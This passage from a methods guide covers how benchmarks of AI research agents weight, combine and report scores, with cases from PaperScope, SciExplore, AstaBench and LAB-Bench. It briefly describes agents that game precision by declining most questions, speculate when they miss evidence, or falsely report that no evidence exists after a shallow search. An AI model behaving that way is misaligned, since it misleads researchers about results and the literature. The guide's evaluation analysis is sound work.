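| Constraint: images stay in the hospital | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Constraint: deals with the second microscope | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Evidence: for each paper, 1 point for reporting the finding correctly and 1 for using it in the design | 6 | 3 | 4 |
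| Feasibility: 2 points for a realistic time estimate and 2 for a test that could show failure | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Novelty: differs from known methods in a way that matters | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 8 (40%) | 16 (80%) |

(The cloud proposal gets one point for feasibility because it plans a test, but only on the first microscope.)

Novelty has a small weight here because it is hard to judge. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) limits its human review to integrity because reviewers can check numbers against the results file, while novelty is subjective. An LLM judge may be a poor substitute for an expert in scoring novelty. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which LLM reviews focused less on novelty than expert reviews did. A specialist in the field should score novelty, and the benchmark should report that score separately.

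Changing the weights can change which proposal ranks first. If novelty counted for more than 36% of the total and the other three headings shared the rest equally, the cloud proposal would come first, even though the hospital couldn't legally use it. A rubric should therefore rule out any proposal that breaks a hard constraint, whatever its total score.

Even the local proposal's 80% hides a serious flaw, since paper C suggests that the software will miss such a rare cell. Paper C is also the best check on whether an agent read the literature, because a model could easily suggest the findings of papers A and B from memory. A builder should include in every problem at least one finding that a model couldn't easily supply from memory, and publish how often agents use it. Here the hospital could also reveal the flaw for very little money by running the local proposal on its own card for two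 days.

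## Combining results into scores that can be compared

When a benchmark adds its task scores into one total, the weights can decide which agent ranks first, just as the weights in a rubric can decide which proposal does. A single total helps someone who has to pick one agent, but it also depends on choices unrelated to the agents, such as how much each task counts and how to score a run that crashes.

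### Close rankings depend on the weights

The totals in *PaperScope* follow the mix of questions in the published run: 50% reasoning, 30% summary, 10% topic induction and 10% solution. For Grok 4, the scores that Xiong and colleagues report give

0.5 × 36 + 0.3 × 53.74 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 48.28 = 40.95

which is the published total. Giving the four categories equal weight changes much of the ranking below the top two:

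| System | Published total (rank) | Equal weights (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 41.0 (1) | 39.5 (1) |
| Kimi K2 | 30.4 (2) | 35.6 (2) |
| o3 deep research | 29.3 (3) | 32.1 (4) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 26.5 (4) | 34.0 (3) |
| ASearcher-Web 7B | 21.6 (7) | 17.3 (14) |
| GPT-5.1 | 17.8 (13) | 23.5 (8) |

Grok 4's first place is much less sensitive to the weights than the other places are. It stays ahead of Kimi K2 as long as reasoning gets more than about 11% of the weight and the other three categories share the rest equally.

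A category's weight is also a poor guide to its influence, because scores vary more in some categories than in others. Among the 14 systems left after excluding two outliers, Grok 4 and Tongyi, reasoning scores range from 0 to 13 and can change the total by at most 6.5 points. Summary scores range from 27 to 57 and can change it by almost 9, so they affect the order of these systems more than reasoning scores do, despite their lower weight.

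In an appendix to *SciExplore*, Tang and colleagues say the total score weights databases and vague descriptions at 20% each, and missing references and tables at 30% each. With these weights, OpenAI Deep Research scores 40.4, but its published total is 49.39. Raising the last two weights to 40% each reproduces 11 of the 13 published totals, but the weights then add up to 120%, so a perfect agent would score 120.

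| System | Published | Stated weights | Equal weights | By number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | **49.4** | **40.4** | 39.2 | 35.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 46.5 | 39.2 | **39.8** | **40.0** |
| Gemini Deep Research | 39.3 | 34.1 | 36.1 | 38.8 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 36.9 | 32.4 | 34.8 | 38.7 |

The apparent mistake doesn't change the order of these four, though it more than doubles OpenAI's lead over Gemini 3 Pro. The choice of weights matters more, since OpenAI's agent falls to fourth if every question counts equally. This is because it did worst of the four on the database tasks, which make up the largest group.

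Of the other two totals, the one for DeepSeek-V3.2 with search fits the stated weights instead of the 120% formula, and the one for GPT-5.1 with search fits neither. As a result, DeepSeek-V3.2 with search (11.1) ranks below GPT-5.1 without search (12.8), although applying either set of weights to both would put DeepSeek slightly ahead.

Equal weights can produce odd results too. The *LABBench2* leaderboard from Edison Scientific averages the scores of 15 parts. One part has 14 cloning tasks and another has 400 tasks on DNA and protein sequences, so one cloning task moves the average as much as about 29 sequence tasks. Figures and tables make up six of the 15 parts because they have three versions each, and every version counts separately.

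A benchmark builder should choose the weight of each category based on the work the agent will do, and should do so before testing any agent. Publishing the category scores lets readers with different needs apply their own weights.

### What happens to failed runs

On *PaperScope*'s solution tasks, GPT-5.1 averages 51.84 in the main results but 12.95 in the detailed ones, and DeepSeek-V3.1 averages 51.65 but 14.18. The detailed results may count empty answers as zero while the main results leave them out. This fits GPT-5.1 almost exactly, since answering 5 of 20 problems with an average of 51.8 would give an average of 12.95 over all 20. It fits DeepSeek-V3.1 less well, because its main average would be 56.7 if it had answered five problems and 47.3 if it had answered six, not 51.65. The other 14 systems have practically the same average in both places, even though several have a lowest score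 of zero. If Xiong and colleagues left out empty answers, they may have done so for only two systems.

With the lower figures, GPT-5.1 would fall from second to fifteenth on solutions, and DeepSeek from third to fourteenth. In the published total, DeepSeek would fall from 26.5 to 22.7, moving from fourth place to sixth, and GPT-5.1 would fall from 17.8 to 13.9, moving from thirteenth to fourteenth. With equal weights, DeepSeek would drop to 24.7 and no longer overtake o3 deep research.

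The topic induction scores also suggest that some questions are missing from the averages. GPT-4o mini has a recall of 18.52% on explicit topics, 33.33% on implicit topics and 25.49% overall. The overall figure matches an average over nine explicit and eight implicit questions, or 17 of the 20. Counting the other three as zero would lower it to 21.7%.

An evaluator should publish the score with failed runs counted as zero, the score over completed runs only, and the number of failures. The score that includes failures is the best guide to what a user would get. The score over completed runs may indicate how the model would perform in more reliable software, but it overstates the performance of an agent that fails mostly on hard questions.

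Some failures aren't the agent's fault. Laurent and colleagues warn that GPT-5.2 Pro's scores on sequence tasks with attached files are too low because its interface doesn't accept the right file types. An evaluator should rerun a question after an outage, or mark it untestable if the interface can't handle it. But an endless loop or a badly formed tool call should count as a failure.

The retry rule needs to be the same for every agent, and the results should include the number of retries. Xiong and colleagues allowed up to ten. With ten retries, an agent that crashes on half its attempts would leave only one question in 2,048 unfinished, so readers couldn't tell how unreliable it was without the retry count.

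### How much 200 questions can show

A different sample of 200 questions would have given different scores on *PaperScope*, and a 95% interval shows by how much. For a share p of n questions answered correctly, Wilson's formula works well even when p is low:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Correct out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 3.7% |
| 13 | 7.8% to 21.0% |
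| 36 | 27.3% to 45.8% |

Grok 4 is clearly better on reasoning than the two systems that scored 13, since its interval lies entirely above theirs. Those two are probably better than the systems that scored 3 or 4, but they can't be distinguished from Kimi K2, which scored 12, or even from DeepSeek-V3.1, which scored 6. However, 16 systems form 120 pairs, and about six pairs would appear to differ by this standard even if all 16 systems were equally good.

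In the smaller categories, only larger differences between systems are reliable. The next table gives estimates of how far apart two systems' scores must be in each category. The estimates are based on an assumed standard deviation across questions of 15 points for summaries and solutions and 30 points for recall.

| Category | Questions | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, near 10% | 100 | 8 points |
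| Summary | 60 | 5 points |
| Topic induction | 20 | 19 points |
| Solution | 20 | 9 points |

On topic induction, DeepSeek's 26% is therefore not reliably better than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 13%. Under the same assumptions, Grok 4's total score is reliably the highest, but those of Kimi K2, o3 deep research and DeepSeek are too close together to rank.

### Comparing agents question by question

These calculations treat each agent's questions as a separate sample. When two agents answer the same questions, an evaluator can compare them more precisely by looking only at the questions where just one agent succeeded.

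Suppose agent A gets 40 of 100 questions right and agent B gets 32. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 8-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. But if the agents differ on only ten questions, with A right on nine and B on one, A is probably better, because equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. If they differ on 40 questions, with A right on 24 and B on 16, equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time. Both cases give the same totals, so others can make this comparison only if the benchmark's developers publish each agent's result on every question.

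Repeated runs address a different kind of chance, because the same agent may solve a question on one run and fail it on the next. Terminal-Bench's science benchmark ran every model three times on each of 70 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code came first with 30.0%. Treating the 210 runs as independent would give a margin of error of about 6 points, but runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so this is too small. Treating the 70 tasks as the sample gives about 11 points, which is slightly too cautious, so the true margin lies between the two.

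Adding new questions usually reduces the uncertainty in a score more than repeating the same ones. Suppose an agent scores 40%, and two-thirds of the variance comes from differences between questions. With 100 questions, running each three times instead of once lowers the standard error from 4.9 points to 4.3. Running 300 questions once each lowers it to 2.8 for the same money.

Published variances also need checking. Tang and colleagues report low variance across four runs of *SciExplore*. On the 39 database tasks, if a single answer changed in one of the runs, the variance would be at least 1.2, yet eight of the 13 systems have a lower reported variance. Partial credit for declined answers might explain this, but reporting the four raw scores would have been clearer.

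When an agent attempts the same task several times, its score also depends on how success is defined. If an agent has a 70% chance of success on each independent attempt, its average score is 70%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 99.8%, and its chance of succeeding all five times is 17%. The average is more useful to a scientist who will run the agent once, while the five-out-of-five score is better for work that nobody will check.

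### Cost, budgets and the harness

An agent can often buy a higher score by spending more. Suppose one agent costs $0.30 per question and gets 60% right, while another costs $1.50 and gets 68%. Running the cheap agent five times and taking the majority answer also costs $1.50. If its errors are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time, and the expensive agent's lead disappears. (Voting helps much less if the agent makes the same mistake every time.)

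In *AstaBench*, Bragg and colleagues publish the cost per problem beside every score. Their software logs how much each agent uses each model and converts that usage into dollars with one frozen price list, so a later price cut doesn't make newer results look more efficient. They also label each agent by whether it used the standard tools, its own interface to the same papers, or entirely different tools.

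One of the suite's tests asks for long answers to computer science questions. These results are from 2025:

| Harness | Model | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smolagents Coder (the model acts by writing code) | GPT-5 | 68.4 ± 4.4 | $0.15 |
| ReAct (a simple loop of notes and tool calls) | GPT-5 | 79.8 ± 3.5 | $0.37 |
| Asta Scholar QA (built for this task) | GPT-5 | 85.9 ± 1.6 | $1.10 |
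| Asta Scholar QA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7 ± 1.4 | $0.13 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | OpenAI's own | 79.4 ± 1.4 | $1.80 |

With GPT-5 as the model, changing the harness changes the score by more than 17 points. In Asta Scholar QA, the purpose-built harness, another model scores at least as well as GPT-5 for about a ninth of the cost. Ai2 built both Asta Scholar QA and the benchmark, which may have helped the harness's scores, though the code for both is open.

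A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to run. In the ReAct harness, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 15.3% over the whole suite at $0.71 per problem, while o3 averaged 39.4% at $0.16. Bragg and colleagues explain that weaker models often take more steps or get stuck in loops.

The suite's overall winner, Ai2's Asta v0, scored 53.0% at $3.40 per problem, while GPT-5 with ReAct scored 44.0% at $0.31. Nearly all of that lead comes from complete research projects, where Asta v0 costs $12.57 per problem. Without that category, Asta v0 averages 47.7% and GPT-5 with ReAct averages 46.7%. For a lab that only needs help with literature, the literature scores are more useful. Asta v0 leads there by 62.2% to 54.6% and costs about twice as much.

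Outside literature research, newer models with the same score can also differ widely in price, speed and token use. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro both score 20% on its AA-AnalystAgent test, but Sonnet costs $1.34 per task and MiMo $0.05. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of professional work, Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 both passed 43.4% of 122 tasks, but Opus took almost three times as long and generated two and a half times as many tokens.

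A weak harness can also make a benchmark look harder than it is. Princeton University's agent leaderboard, *HAL*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published results, after a switch to a harness that uses Claude Code. The team also corrected some grading errors by hand and then declared the benchmark solved.

The instructions are also part of the set-up. In October 2025, Bragg and colleagues rewrote the instructions for *AstaBench*'s paper-search tasks to reflect the scoring more fairly. General agents then scored higher at finding papers, and costs on the search tasks roughly doubled. Ai2's own paper finder had more than twice the score of its nearest rival before the change, and led by 39.7% to 26.4% afterwards.

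For a fair comparison, every agent should have the same cost and time limits per question and know them in advance. Testing at two cost limits, say $0.50 and $5, is better than testing at one, because the best agent at the lower limit may not be the best at the higher one. Giving agents the same number of searches is a poor substitute, since one agent may read five abstracts per search and another fifty papers. A commercial product with no adjustable limit can still be included in the table with its actual cost and running time.

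### Credit for declining to answer

If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, an agent gets the best score by always guessing. Xiong and colleagues observed that Grok 4 tended to speculate when it had missed the evidence. A researcher would usually prefer "I don't know", because a wrong number can end up in a paper.

*LAB-Bench*, the biology benchmark that came before *LABBench2*, lets a model decline to answer. Its literature questions, LitQA2, are multiple-choice and include an option for insufficient information. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and precision is the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly.

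Precision alone is easy to exploit by declining questions. Suppose three agents are given the same 100 questions. Agent A answers all of them and gets 60 right, for a precision of 60%. Agent B declines 30 and gets 56 right and 14 wrong, for a precision of 80%. Agent C declines 95 and gets the other five right, for a precision of 100%.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 56% | 5% |
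| Precision | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Harmonic mean of the two | 60% | 66% | 10% |
| Right minus wrong | 20 | 42 | 5 |

The third row is the formula that Tang and colleagues give for database tasks and vague descriptions in *SciExplore*, 2C / (2C + 2I + N), where C, I and N are the numbers of correct, incorrect and declined answers. They describe it as penalising wrong and missing answers equally, but a declined answer adds half as much to the denominator as a wrong one. Every published score is a whole number divided by 39 or 32, as plain accuracy would give, so it is unclear whether the formula affected the scores.

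The last row is easier to adapt. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, answering raises an agent's expected score only when its chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. A builder can choose the penalty based on how much harm a wrong answer would do, and should tell the agents what it is.

Too much credit for declining to answer would reward agents that give up early. In one *SciExplore* run, an agent looking for mutations in a gene made a couple of searches, found no direct match and reported that no evidence existed. That report should count as a wrong answer, not an honest refusal, because it makes a false claim about the literature.

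### Human baselines

A score of 40% may be poor or excellent, depending on how well a specialist would do under the same conditions. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, compares several models with experts on *LAB-Bench*. The models scored below the experts on every task except LitQA2, where a search tool greatly raised their scores.

This doesn't mean that the models search the literature better than experts. The search tool came preloaded with all the papers behind the LitQA2 questions, so a model had to find the right paper in a small library that contained it. A fair comparison would give people the same library and search tool, or make the models search the whole literature.

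The human scores don't carry over to LitQA3, the successor in *LABBench2*, either. It has 168 questions, most of them new, and asks for written answers instead of multiple-choice ones. On the task types the two benchmarks share, models' accuracy dropped by 26% to 46%. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to written answers and more realistic tasks. Plotting both versions on one chart would give the false impression that models had suddenly become less capable.

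*SciExplore* has a human baseline for its database tasks. Summed across hop counts, people solved 20 of the 39 tasks and Tongyi, the best agent, solved 17. This gap is too small to be reliable. The human score is probably also lower because Tang and colleagues kept only questions that annotators couldn't solve within ten minutes.

Anyone who publishes a human baseline should state how many people took part, their field, the time and tools they had, and whether they could decline to answer. Most projects can afford to test three specialists on 40 of the questions, and they should report the agents' scores on the same 40 beside the specialists' scores.

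### A reporting sheet

The sheet below describes an invented test of one agent on 120 questions, each of which takes several papers to answer. A benchmark with more tasks would have separate entries for each task in the five rows from "Failures" to "Human score".

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Name and dated version; reasoning effort set to high |
| Harness | Name and version; full instructions published |
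| Benchmark | Version 1.2; no changes to the questions |
| Dates | 10 to 12 November 2026 |
| Tools | BM25 over passages, 10 results per search; page images available |
| Access | Fixed collection of 50,000 papers; no internet, no library login |
| Budget | Limit of $1 and 30 minutes per question; average spent $0.62 and 11 minutes |
| Runs | Three per question, 360 in all |
| Failures | 9 runs failed after two retries and count as wrong |
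| Declined | 24 runs; no penalty for wrong answers |
| Score | 126 of 360 runs correct (35.0%); 35.9% without the failed runs |
| 95% interval | 27% to 44%, treating the 120 questions as the sample |
| Human score | Three specialists on 40 of the questions, one hour each: 71%; agent on the same 40: 37% |
| Combined score | Weights fixed before testing; rank also given with equal weights |
| Files | Result of every run, with logs and costs |
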